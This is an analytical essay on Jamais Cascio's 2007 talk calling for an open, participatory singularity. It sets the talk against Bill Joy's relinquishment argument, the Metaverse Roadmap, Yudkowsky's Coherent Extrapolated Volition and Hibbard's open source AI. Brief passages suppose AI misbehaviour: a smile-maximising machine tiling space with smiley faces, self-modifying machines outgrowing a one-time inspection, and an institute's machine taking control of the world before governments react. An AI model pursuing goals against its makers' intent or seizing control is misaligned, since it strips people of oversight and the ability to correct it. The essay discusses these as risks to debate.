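# Jamais Cascio's "Openness and the Metaverse Singularity" (2007) and the case for open development

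## What was Cascio arguing against, and where did the case for openness begin?

"Openness and the Metaverse Singularity" is a talk that the American futurist Jamais Cascio gave in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced artificial intelligence in San Francisco. Cascio argued that as many people as possible should take part in building machines more intelligent than humans, and that the work should be open to public inspection. He had worked out the core of this case several years earlier, in a dispute over whether the world should give up such technologies altogether.

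In the 1990s Cascio worked for Global Business Network, a firm that specialised in scenario planning, which uses descriptions of possible futures to help people test their choices rather than to predict what will happen. In 2003 he and the writer Alex Steffen founded WorldChanging, a website about tools and ideas for a better future. According to the Transhumanism Wiki, he left in early 2006 and continued writing at his own site, Open the Future. In *WorldChanging.com*, an online panel discussion (Lebkowsky, 2004), he described himself as a "freelance world-builder" who made up plausible futures for business and government clients and for science fiction television and games.

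### The singularity and the 2007 summit

The singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to change the world faster than people can foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the idea influentially in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to create entities of greater-than-human intelligence soon, causing a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought existing models of the world would stop working at that point, and wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Cascio would later reject the idea that the change was beyond control.

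By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several ideas. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, written for the magazine *Reason*, Bailey (2007) reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute behind the summit, sorted them into three schools. Vinge's followers stress that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds, much as nobody can see into a black hole. Accelerationists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolate the exponential growth of information technology and expect people to merge with their machines before 2050. Believers in an intelligence explosion, an idea Yudkowsky traced to the mathematician I. J. Good, describe a feedback loop in which an intelligence that can improve intelligence becomes better at improving it. Cascio's argument does not depend on choosing one of these schools. He grouped artificial intelligence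 with nanotechnology and biotechnology, and asked who should control all three.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, convened the summit at the Palace of Fine Arts on 8 and 9 September. Bailey summarized its chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human machine would be friendly to humans. Tyler Emerson (2007), the institute's executive director, announced the theme as "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. He listed 17 speakers, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Cascio. Emerson complained that only a small group of scientists understood the central issues, and he kept the ticket price to $50 to draw a large crowd.

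The size of the crowd is uncertain. Bailey counted about 600 people. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Omohundro (2007) put the figure at about 1,000, including representatives of more than 40 media outlets. He had spoken at the event and sat on the institute's advisory board.

### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

In his report, Bailey recalled Bill Joy when he discussed whether anyone should build such machines at all. Joy (2000) called for a halt in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He was an unlikely person to do so, because he had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had written widely used software.

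Joy argued that the technologies of the twenty-first century would be easier to use for mass destruction than the weapons of the twentieth. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote, and he coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for what individuals or small groups might then do. Joy thought self-replication made the danger worse, because an engineered organism or a self-copying robot can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Governments had kept most weapons research in their own laboratories, but companies all over the world were developing these new technologies because they promised enormous profits.

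Joy considered defence and rejected it. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that such a shield could turn on the biosphere itself, as an immune system turns on the body in autoimmune disease. He raised similar objections to shields against robots and engineered organisms, arguing that they could not be ready in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats themselves. He also held that nanotechnology is far easier to use destructively than constructively.

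That left what Joy called relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and, to that end, accept limits on what they tried to find out. Joy knew this conflicted with a long attachment to open access to information, but he thought the risk of extinction was reason enough to reconsider that attachment.

Joy drew on a mixed history. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear work before the United Nations, which never adopted it, and an arms race followed. Joy feared a similar race over the new technologies, calling it "perhaps the greatest risk", because one is very hard to end once it starts. His hopeful example was biological weapons. The United States had abandoned them unilaterally, reasoning that once somebody had done the work of inventing a weapon, others could easily copy it, and a 1972 treaty extended the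 renunciation to other states. Joy wanted to do the same for commercial technologies, with inspections of companies and computer networks modelled on those for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale". Scientists would take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and that companies would fight for their trade secrets.

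Cascio debated Joy in the same month the article appeared. Cascio (2004) recalled the exchange in *Open the Future*, an essay whose copy at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies is dated 19 February 2004. By his account, Joy called for a top-down international regime over knowledge-enabled technologies and drew explicit parallels with nuclear weapons. Joy was more careful on this point in his article, where he called the nuclear problem of 1945 simpler than the new one because inspectors could measure radioactivity and tell civilian work from military work reasonably well.

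Joy and Cascio both wanted transparency. Joy wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that nobody was doing the forbidden work, while Cascio wanted everyone to see how the work was done.

### The argument of "Open the Future"

Cascio begins the essay with two groups of people who take the singularity seriously. Enthusiasts say that it is coming whatever people do, and that abundance will follow. Opponents, among whom he counts deep ecologists and religious fundamentalists, regard the technologies as inherently cataclysmic and want to control or eliminate them. Cascio thinks both groups make the mistake of treating people as victims of the change. "The future doesn't just happen to us," he writes. He believes, as scenario planners tend to, that people can choose the future they want and work for it.

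He then argues against a ban. Efforts to control powerful technologies, he says, only drive development underground, into secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations. His examples are the US National Security Agency, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the agricultural company Monsanto, all of which he saw as working without public oversight. He also cites secret bioweapons laboratories that defy the treaties against them as evidence that relinquishment cannot work, though the biological weapons regime was Joy's best evidence that it can.

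Dale Carrico, a critic of technology politics, described this objection as the typical rejoinder to Joy in an April 2004 column, which he republished as *Technology and Terror* (2006). Carrico agreed that a ban would tend to push the work toward the least scrupulous people, but he pointed out that laws against murder do not eliminate murder, and nobody takes this as a reason to repeal them. The same point applies to Cascio's version of the objection. To judge whether the treaty was worth having despite a few hidden laboratories, one would need to know how many there would have been without it, and Cascio offers no estimate. Carrico preferred regulation to either banning the technologies or leaving them to the market.

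Cascio gives rivalry between states as another reason bans would fail. He argues that no nation will risk falling behind its competitors in machine intelligence or molecular manufacturing, whatever treaties it has signed, because governments fear an opponent's lead more than uncontrolled change. He calls such a lead a "singularity gap", after the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that drove the early nuclear arms race. Joy also feared a race for these technologies, but he concluded that the world had to agree on limits before it began, while Cascio thought no agreement would hold.

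This fits a little awkwardly with the essay's opening, where Cascio denies that the singularity is inevitable, because he now describes a world in which governments will pursue it regardless. His answer is that the need for power drives the process, not technology by itself. People have learned to restrain power, and he credits democracy, free expression and transparency with curbing its worst excesses in the twentieth century. The choice he leaves open is therefore mostly about who holds the technology and who can see what they are doing with it.

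#### Knowledge as a defence

In the essay's central argument, Cascio tries to turn Joy's own premise against him. If the dangerous uses of a technology require mainly knowledge, Cascio reasons, then so do the defences. People who wish to do harm will obtain the technology despite any restriction, so secrecy mostly keeps knowledge from the vastly larger number of people who would use it to protect others. Knowledge also grows faster as it spreads, so publication should strengthen the defenders more than the attackers.

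The argument depends heavily on its first step. An attack and the defence against it both depend on knowledge, but that does not make them equally difficult, and Joy had already argued that destruction is easier. Cascio does not reply to this directly in his essay. Later evidence on open development is relevant, but in 2004 he relied on analogies.

Cascio's case for openness draws mainly on open source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and reuse. He says that many developers who each want a program to be secure will make it harder to attack than a company's employees, who must worry about market share and trade secrets. He calls this advantage demonstrable, though he cites no measurements. He argues that broad access to the tools of biotechnology or nanotechnology would likewise let millions of people look for dangerous errors.

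Cascio writes that the new technologies may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but "they emerge like computer viruses". Public ignorance of how software works has never stopped a virus. It gives a knowledgeable few power over everyone else and lets companies deny that their products have flaws. Publishing source code may help a few people write new viruses, but it also lets a great many users find and fix the weak points.

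Cascio's third example is Folding@Home, a research project in which tens of thousands of volunteers lent their home computers to the study of how proteins fold, which matters for treating disease. The project does show, as Cascio argues, that people without expertise can help. But the volunteers only had to download a program that used their computers' processing power. They did not need to understand any biology, so the example supports wide participation better than it supports the wide release of dangerous know-how.

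#### Terrorists, and a civil defence network

Cascio accepts his opponents' likely objection that terrorists and dictators would use open information to make weapons. "They will," he answers, adding that they already do so under existing restrictions. He writes of "when (not if)" a terrorist misuses biotechnology, and claims that a worldwide swarm of people looking for a remedy would find one much sooner than officials worried about taking the blame.

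His example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's announcement in early 2003 that it would upgrade its air-quality monitoring stations to detect certain germs that terrorists might release. Cascio explains that analysing air samples quickly takes a great deal of computing, which limits the number of monitors and the variety of germs they can recognise. After an alarm, officials would need time to confirm the finding and then to work out a treatment.

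In Cascio's alternative, "CivilDefense@Home", the stations send their data to millions of home computers. The network has more capacity than a handful of overloaded supercomputers, so it can check the samples faster and against a longer list of pathogens. When one computer flags a possible match, others quickly repeat the analysis to confirm it. Any biotechnology researcher with time and equipment can then download the data and start work on a countermeasure. Some of them will duplicate each other's work, which Cascio accepts in order to bring in a wider range of experience. Government laboratories continue their own search in secret. He thought existing technology was already sufficient for both this system and the attack.

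It is an attractive example but an easy one. The network shares sensor readings and spare computing time, which are of little use to an attacker. Nobody in the story has to decide whether to publish the method for making the pathogen, which is the kind of knowledge Joy wanted to limit.

#### Five first steps

Cascio did not expect a fully open system to appear quickly. He thought half-measures would still improve on a clampdown, and proposed five:

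1. Reopen academic discussion by lifting the limits that security fears had placed on research and publication after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
2. Use open source software in public institutions, so that citizens can read the code behind government. Cascio saw slight value in this for word processing and the greatest value for electronic voting.
3. Put research that the public has paid for into the public domain.
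4. Reform copyright and other intellectual property law so that it rewards innovation and stops handing companies windfalls long after the innovators have died.
5. Open the research of those who are developing the powerful technologies themselves.

Most of the list would have suited any campaigner for open software or freer copyright at the time, whether or not a singularity was coming. Only the fifth item, which Cascio calls "in many ways, the critical step", directly asks anything of the people building artificial intelligence or nanotechnology. He names no way to compel them. He notes that some leading figures had said they wanted to keep their work open, and hopes that early successes would attract more participants and thereby bring more influence over policy.

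Near the end, Cascio writes that the greatest danger comes from those who would keep the singularity's power for themselves and hide its secrets from the public. He calls instead for "an open singularity, one that we can all be a part of". He presented that idea at the summit in 2007, drawing on the Metaverse Roadmap, a study of virtual worlds.

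## How does the talk get from virtual worlds to an open singularity?

Cascio probably gave the talk on Sunday 9 September, the summit's second day. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published the text without a delivery date, but the date in the page's web address is 9 September. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (Orban, 2007) covers the Saturday morning and does not list Cascio among the speakers, though he could have spoken that afternoon.

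The IEET copy also omits the talk's first paragraph, which appears in a reprint on KurzweilAI, Ray Kurzweil's website. In it, Cascio asks the audience a question from Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine: are we being good ancestors? Cascio thought everyday technologies might shape the answer more often than grand projects do, and he gave this as the reason he was "going to talk a bit about video games."

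### The Metaverse Roadmap

The games came from *Metaverse Roadmap* (Smart, Cascio and Paffendorf, 2007), a study Cascio had helped write earlier that year. The novelist Neal Stephenson had coined "metaverse" in *Snow Crash* (1992) for an immersive virtual world. The study widened the term to mean the convergence of digitally enhanced physical reality and persistent virtual spaces. It forecasts developments up to 2017 and speculates up to 2025.

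The work began at an invitation-only meeting at the research institute SRI International on 5 and 6 May 2006. The Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit of which Smart was president, organised it. Elon University's *Metaverse Roadmap Summit, 2006* reports that 40 futurists, technologists, academics and entrepreneurs attended, while Smart and colleagues report 50 experts. The game designer Raph Koster, who attended, described in *Thoughts on the Metaverse Summit* a tug of war between people who pictured the metaverse as a separate virtual world and those who wanted to lay web data over the real one.

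The singularity also came up at that meeting. Zuckerman (2006), in *opening sessions at the metaverse roadmap conference*, noted that one speaker asked where people would want to live after "the leap to the trans-human", meaning Kurzweil's version of the singularity. Cascio told an interviewer from Elon University that technologies which reduce people's ability to take part in the planet's evolution are "inherently unethical". Sixteen months later, he said nearly the same about the singularity.

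Smart and colleagues built their scenarios by crossing two ranges of technology. One runs from augmentation, which adds information or controls to the real world, to simulation, which models a world of its own. The other runs from intimate technologies, which deal with the identity and actions of a person or object, to external ones, which deal with the world around the user. The four combinations are:

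- **Virtual worlds** (simulation, intimate): artificial places that people enter as an avatar, or digital body. Examples in 2007 were the fantasy game World of Warcraft and Second Life, a social world whose users made objects and kept some rights over them.
- **Mirror worlds** (simulation, external): models of the real world, filled with maps and data from sensors. Google Earth was the best-known example.
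- **Augmented reality** (augmentation, external): information laid over what a person sees or hears. Early forms included navigation screens in cars, and Japanese phones that read square barcodes on posters and food packaging.
- **Lifelogging** (augmentation, intimate): a running record of what happens to a person or an object. Nike and Apple sold a system that logged people's runs, and Justin Kan broadcast his life on the web around the clock from a small camera on his head.

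Smart and colleagues also put 22 questions to the 50 experts, 30 of whom replied, and to visitors to the project's website. One question asked what share of internet users in the more developed countries would use a 3D avatar at least once a week in 2016 for something other than games and entertainment. The experts' average answer was 50%, and the public's was 52%. Smart and colleagues wrote that participants expected "only a limited non-entertainment adoption" of avatars, which doesn't fit a forecast of half of all users. Both forecasts were far too high. In 2016 most people in those countries still met, learned and shopped online through ordinary pages, photographs and video.

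The study acknowledged that its forecasts might be wrong, citing a 1989 book on failed forecasts for the finding that even the best long-range technology forecasts succeed only about half the time. In *Metaverse Roadmap Report*, a post announcing the study, Cascio (2007) said that the study's goal was to provoke rather than to predict. He repeated the point at the summit, so a bad forecast about avatars does little harm to his argument there.

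Cascio drew mostly on the Roadmap's politics. Smart and colleagues thought abuses of power would become harder if everyone could see what everyone else was doing, but easier if the rich and powerful could see other people's information while hiding their own. They thought mirror worlds would be democratic only to the extent that everyone could consult and annotate them. They also reported that most participants expected open source virtual worlds to grow but most commerce to stay in company-owned worlds.

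Koster's *Metaverse Roadmap doc is out* drew a long complaint from a reader called Prok, who thought the framework's four categories were arbitrary and suggested business, entertainment, socialising and education as an equally good set. Paffendorf answered that the model was useful because it connected things usually discussed separately. He could now place Facebook, for example, under lifelogging. Prok also objected that "tiny groups of people all in the same sect" should not be planning how to digitise the world. Paffendorf pointed to the project's public events and invited more criticism. Cascio himself would make a similar objection to the singularity movement.

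Cascio expected a second version of the Roadmap to follow. The project held another workshop at Stanford in February 2008. According to *Metaverse Roadmap Summit* (2008), a speaker there from the virtual-world developer Electric Sheep Company said that corporate clients wanted to be able to get their data out of virtual worlds.

### From better software to machine minds

At the summit Cascio proposed that the four scenarios "could also represent four pathways to a Singularity", and said that Smart and Paffendorf were not to blame for the idea. His reasoning starts from what users would want. A virtual world would be better with virtual people whom users could not tell from human-controlled characters. A mirror world would produce more data than anyone could follow, so it would need sophisticated machine analysts. People using augmented reality would need agents to filter out and emphasise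 the right information. A lifelogger would need a companion to index years of memories in a personally meaningful way. Cascio thought this companion would probably have to become "a virtual shadow" by learning to imitate its owner's thinking.

Cascio admits that none of these systems would have to be aware of itself or able to modify itself. He adds that "in time, each could lead to that point", but he doesn't say how. A filter can become very good without gaining either ability. This is the least supported step in the talk, but little of what follows depends on it. His claims about who should build machine minds would apply equally if those minds came from a military laboratory or a search engine.

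The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had a more direct route in mind. Galili (2007) lists his summit talk as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". Goertzel wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can pursue many complex goals and apply what it learns in one setting to another. According to IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), he saw virtual worlds as incubators because they spare developers the constant trouble of physical sensors and moving parts. The Roadmap had made a similar suggestion in passing, calling virtual worlds low-risk places to test autonomous machines.

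*Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), a UgoTrade blog post based partly on an interview with Goertzel, explains that robots are expensive and slow to work with, whereas a company can cheaply release virtual pets or babies into a world full of people who will teach them. Goertzel's company, Novamente, had just announced a partnership with Electric Sheep to do this. Cascio expected people to bring artificial intelligence into virtual worlds because users would find it helpful, while Goertzel expected virtual worlds to help produce it.

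Goertzel's plan also shows that many people can take part without the software being open. Thousands of players might teach a Novamente parrot without ever seeing its proprietary code. Goertzel was considering an open source project, OpenCog, but had not decided how much of the code to release. He told UgoTrade that it was unclear whether open source would make such a machine safer.

### The argument for an open singularity

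Having reached machine minds, Cascio argues in five steps:

1. Software carries the choices, biases and desires of the people who make it. He argues for this with examples.
2. The first machine minds will carry them too. He argues for this as well.
3. The danger lies in biases that people cannot see. He gives a brief reason.
4. Trust depends on transparency, and transparency requires openness. He asserts both parts.
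5. Everyone whom the singularity would affect should have a part in shaping it, starting early. He argues for the participation and mostly asserts the need to start early.

Cascio argues well that software contains biases. Some are obvious, such as copy protection, while others are harder to notice, such as operating system routines that favour one program over its competitors. He mentions allegations that some voting machines were designed to be easy to hack, but says most bias is unconscious, because programmers build in whatever seems obviously right to them.

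The metaverse lets Cascio show each kind of bias in a product his audience could imagine using. A lifelogging device might refuse to record copyrighted music. An augmented reality filter might make sponsors easier to see and their competitors harder to see. Someone might design a mirror world to widen the gap between people with information and people without it. The designers of a virtual world might unintentionally exclude people by offering only bodies "sprung from the fevered imagination of perpetual adolescents".

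Cascio argues that a machine mind would carry its makers' influence even if people did not write its code. The hardest case he knew of was evolutionary software, in which a program generates many variants and keeps those that do best. Developers may not understand the result, but they still choose the goal and the test that determines which variants survive, so he concludes that their preferences remain in it. The first machine minds would likewise reflect human decisions about which characteristics to encourage and what counts as progress. He sees this as an opportunity, because it gives people a real chance to make the singularity benefit them.

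Cascio's claim covers only that first generation. He allows that later intelligences may be able to reshape their own minds, and people who expected an intelligence explosion worried most about these. Knowing what the makers put into the first version would help predict later ones only if enough of it survived the changes.

Cascio thinks hidden bias is more dangerous than bias as such, because people have learned from software errors not to trust computers completely and can allow for a bias they know about. He asks the audience to imagine developers who sincerely promise that a machine has our best interests in mind but mean something different by the phrase than we do. Questioning these developers would not help much, because they are not lying. Somebody with other assumptions would have to examine the machine.

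Cascio then says, "Trust depends upon transparency. Transparency, in turn, requires openness," but offers no further support. The first sentence is plausible for a technology with such large effects, although people trust many things whose workings they have never seen. The second is more doubtful. Joy's relinquishment relied on transparency to inspectors, who could examine a company's software without the company publishing it. Cascio does not explain why that would not be enough. Publishing code also may not make its biases visible if its developers cannot understand it, as in his own example of evolved software.

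Cascio argues for participation on other grounds. If the singularity would transform everyone's life, he says, bringing it about without including everyone would be "profoundly unethical". He also makes the practical argument that decisions made without regard to most people's interests would cause conflicts and might even trigger the catastrophes the audience feared. He insists, too, that nobody can add democracy at the end. That is plausible if early design choices are hard to reverse, but he gives no example of a technology where late participation failed.

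### Open access and open source

Cascio makes two demands, one stronger than the other. The weaker is for an "open access" singularity, by which he means that more people should take part in the conversation. Researchers usually use the term for publications that anyone may read free of charge. He calls Kurzweil's books "a solid first step" and wants the discussion to reach beyond a self-selected group of technologists and philosophers. He warns that talk of friendly AI will be meaningless if only the few hundred people in the room decide what it means. He admits that he probably does not know how to democratise the singularity, but says that those who want a singularity should work at least as hard on including the rest of the world as on making it happen.

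A company could meet this demand without publishing any code. Cascio would prefer to go much further and "open source" the singularity, so that millions of collaborators can examine the software and models, look for flaws, and help write code that reflects a wider range of interests. This comes closest to solving the problem of unconscious bias, because outsiders may notice assumptions that seemed too obvious to the original programmers to mention.

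Cascio concedes that accidents will happen and that a few people will try to do harm, but repeats his earlier argument that spreading knowledge helps the defenders. He also cites digital security and the worldwide response to the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease, as proof that openness makes such risks more manageable, but gives no details of either.

The two demands are easy to confuse. IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) reduces the talk to the stronger one, while KurzweilAI's introduction to its reprint of the talk highlights open access.

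Cascio hardly discusses banning the technology in the talk. He mentions Joy only as the source of the phrase "knowledge-enabled", and he had made his case against relinquishment in an earlier essay. At the summit he argues mainly against secrecy, especially commercial secrecy. The audience already wanted to build these machines, so it made sense to argue with them about how to do it.

Cascio ends the talk by giving "open" four meanings: transparent, participatory, available to all, and "filled with an abundance of options". The first two correspond roughly to his arguments about hidden bias and fairness. The other two get less attention. Publishing software does not give everyone the computers to run it, and he does not say how a singularity would leave people with more options. "Participatory singularity" would be a reasonable name for the whole vision, though he does not use it in the talk.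 His nearest phrase is "participatory panopticon", which describes a society in which ordinary people record everything around them.

### The axis that the Roadmap lacked

In June, a reader named Justin had commented under *Metaverse Roadmap Report* that the scenarios might have used another axis, "something like Open / Closed or Network / Hierarchy", though he wondered whether it would be too political for the project. Cascio does not mention the suggestion at the summit, but he in effect adds that axis. He says that any of the four worlds could easily become a dystopia, and that the bad versions would all have very unequal control over information and access to it. Each scenario therefore has an open form and a closed one, and that difference matters more to him than the difference between, say, a mirror world and a virtual one.

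Cascio described the closed end more fully that autumn, in a talk to Stanford University's Metaverse Meetup. UgoTrade's *If The Metaverse Goes Wrong* (3 December 2007) reports his warning that it would be a "dark world" with only a few points of light. He said that people already lived with asymmetric transparency, in which the powerful can find out what everyone else is doing, but others can scrutinize them only with great effort. One of his slides showed surveillance cameras around a Barcelona square named after George Orwell.

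Cascio still saw benefits in monitoring. He spoke of a project to predict pandemics from public databases and newspapers, and he had proposed that people with camera phones document environmental damage. Brad Templeton, chairman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, judged the same technology more harshly, arguing that building the tools of a police state makes one inevitable and that transparent utopias remain hypothetical.

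The blogger asked Cascio who would get the logs these systems keep of their users. He answered that the question was about control. He thought complete individual control would be wonderful but was unlikely, so people should fight for as much as they could get and expect a compromise. In a later post he suggested that people who could not protect their privacy could spread false information about themselves instead. At the summit he had asked the makers of powerful machines to be open, but he did not ask the same of the people those machines watched.

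## How did the singularity community respond?

Few people answered Cascio in print. About two weeks after the summit, IEET posted a short notice linking to a recording, but did not comment on the argument. It added that a team from the Singularity Institute had interviewed Cascio the night before the summit and had since put the video on the institute's website. The institute was evidently happy to publicise him, but neither Yudkowsky nor any other leading figure there seems to have published a reply.

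The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling quoted a long passage from the talk in a blog post, *We Need an Open Singularity, Noted Futurist Declaims*. He wrote that he was "really enjoying this", but he thought "artificial intelligence" had so little to do with real computing that people should drop the term, as chemists dropped "phlogiston", the substance once thought to escape from burning things. His post shows that someone can like the talk without believing in superhuman machines. Most of Cascio's examples of bias concern ordinary software.

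Some readers of the KurzweilAI reprint praised open source. Others objected that democracy lets a majority coerce everyone else, a problem Cascio had not discussed. One reader regretted that so few people had replied.

In his own talk at the summit, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) mentioned that somebody there had challenged Cascio, apparently about international cooperation. Cascio had answered with the example of the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5% of its funding to study the ethical, legal and social implications of genetic work. This is a modest start on the method that Cascio said he lacked, since paying for such studies gets specialists to think about the public's interests without giving the public a say.

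### Other answers at the summit

J. Storrs Hall, a research fellow at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, came closest to Cascio's position. Bailey reports that Hall wanted robots to be open source. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out to Hall that people already live with "superhuman psychopaths", meaning corporations, and have not been wiped out. Hall thought this was partly because outsiders must audit company books, and that people would trust machines more if more of their code were open to inspection. But only a few professionals see a company's accounts in an audit, which is much less open than publishing them. Hall had himself mentioned Enron, whose auditors approved false accounts. He also expected a very intelligent machine to be able to change its own code, so one inspection would not be enough.

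James Hughes, a sociologist and IEET's executive director, was more inclined to restrict access. He suggested that people might need a licence to use an advanced expert system, as they do to drive a car. He compared the most powerful systems to nuclear weapons, saying that if only governments should own such weapons, perhaps only governments should own machine minds above a certain level. He offered this as a thought for later discussion, and in his abstract he specified accountable democratic government. He was also willing to talk about banning some technologies, and noted that about 40 countries already restricted trade in encryption software and supercomputers under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996.

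Bailey objected that governments can be psychopaths too, and that nobody could permanently stop people from building such machines in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope the Singularity Institute would build a friendly one first. Cascio had started from the same worry about secret builders but had concluded instead that the knowledge should be spread as widely as possible.

Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, spoke about "open source physical security". In *Open source security for nanotechnology*, she explained this as extending the security principles of open source software to physical space, and admitted that someone still had to work out how. According to the abstract of a later talk, Upcoming's *Open Source Sensing*, she wanted citizens to control the sensors, and the sensors to gather only the minimum data that neighbours need to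 satisfy reasonable concerns about one another. In *Sensing Technology As Open Source's New Frontier*, destinyland, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot, quoted her prediction that only open source defences would be likely to keep pace with new weapons. Cascio had made nearly the same argument, and both used an analogy with computer viruses. But Peterson was stricter about surveillance, and her minimal sensors differ greatly from his "participatory panopticon".

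### Who decides what "friendly" means?

Cascio wanted a great many people to help decide what a friendly machine would be, and to start early. Three years before the summit, Yudkowsky (2004) had proposed something very different in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which was that the machine itself should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and begin from that.

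Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extends this idea to everyone, defining humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

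To find this out, the machine would model people's minds and predict how their wishes would develop, including how they would influence one another. It would keep track of three quantities:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
- **Muddle** is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

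The machine would then look for wishes that many people share. It would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should stop safely and make the failure obvious.

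Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules within two days of writing them, and left the correction in the text. He came to see the whole procedure as only a starting point, meant to ask humanity what should replace it. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* records that he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately. The proposal is more useful for understanding how he approached the problem than for learning what he was ready to build.

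Cascio and Yudkowsky agreed that programmers, in Yudkowsky's words, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The two men differed over whether to consult people as they are now or to estimate what those people would think later.

Yudkowsky opposed direct voting because people often make choices they would reject on reflection. Bailey reports that Yudkowsky asked the summit audience to imagine what values the ancient Greeks might have put into their machines. Those machines would surely have blocked a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. A worldwide consultation in 2007 might have preserved that year's moral errors in the same way. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over gradually, as people became wise enough for it.

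Yudkowsky also thought it was too early for the discussion Cascio wanted. Until someone solved the technical problem of giving a machine stable goals, nobody's wishes would affect the outcome. A machine trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, whatever its makers had intended. Yudkowsky found arguments about ideal outcomes so distracting that he made members of SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, donate to the Singularity Institute before they could speculate about the results of his procedure. They had to donate $10 to do so for 48 hours, or $1,000 to do so until the singularity.

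Cascio's argument about hidden bias applies to this plan, although he did not direct it there. Somebody has to define "knew more", choose how far to extrapolate and decide what counts as agreement, and sincere programmers could build in assumptions they never notice. Yudkowsky conceded part of this, writing that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision". As a safeguard he considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but that would still leave nearly everyone out of the decision. He also guessed that merely seeing the machine's reasoning would hurt people, which is hard to reconcile with Cascio's claim that trust depends on transparency.

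Yudkowsky's Greek example is a strong objection to a single vote that binds everyone afterwards, but a weaker one to continuing public involvement, which lets people correct earlier mistakes. Cascio seems to have had something like continuing involvement in mind. But people can correct mistakes only if the first machine leaves them able to change course, and Yudkowsky feared that it might not.

Neither of them solved the problem of majority coercion that the KurzweilAI readers had raised. Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he thought programmers who wrote one would be taking over the world.

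### Hibbard's case for open source AI

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought Yudkowsky's main mistake was to neglect politics. His *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) argued that people's extrapolated wishes might never converge, and that if the institute's machine then shut itself down, nothing would stop somebody else from building a different one. Hibbard also doubted that a small group could keep control of such a project. He predicted that the US government would take it over and threaten the researchers with prison if they continued. He compared this to what happened to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who ran into trouble with the government in 1977 when he tried to patent an encryption device.

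Hibbard presented his alternative, *Open Source AI*, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008. The paper does not cite Cascio, but it also concludes that the design should be open. Its first argument is about agents, people who act on behalf of others, as legislators do for citizens and executives do for a company's owners. Agents may serve themselves instead, and transparency is an essential tool for preventing this. Superhuman AI would affect everyone, so its designers and funders represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not". Hibbard wanted law and public opinion to recognise this, and argued that preventing corruption would then require an open source design.

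Cascio worried mostly about honest designers who cannot see their own assumptions, while Hibbard worried about designers who give in to temptation. Publishing the code helps with hidden assumptions if outsiders can understand it, but it helps with temptation only if the designers run the code they published.

Hibbard's second argument for openness was that it would help people find errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that a machine would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard thought this impossible, because a machine has to carry out its intentions in the physical world and nobody can prove what it will achieve there. He thought the next best thing was to let as many intelligent people as possible search the design for flaws. Even if a proof existed, he added, it might contain mistakes, and outsiders would need to see the design to check that it met the proof's conditions.

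Hibbard found the Singularity Institute's political position "puzzling". Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics, yet insisted that AI must obey strict constraints to avoid disaster. Hibbard asked who would enforce them, if not governments, and whether the institute meant to build a machine that would take control of the world before governments could react. If so, he asked, why did it go to such trouble to hold public summits? He acknowledged that the institute was changing. Ben Goertzel had become its director of research in early 2007, and it was now sponsoring OpenCog.

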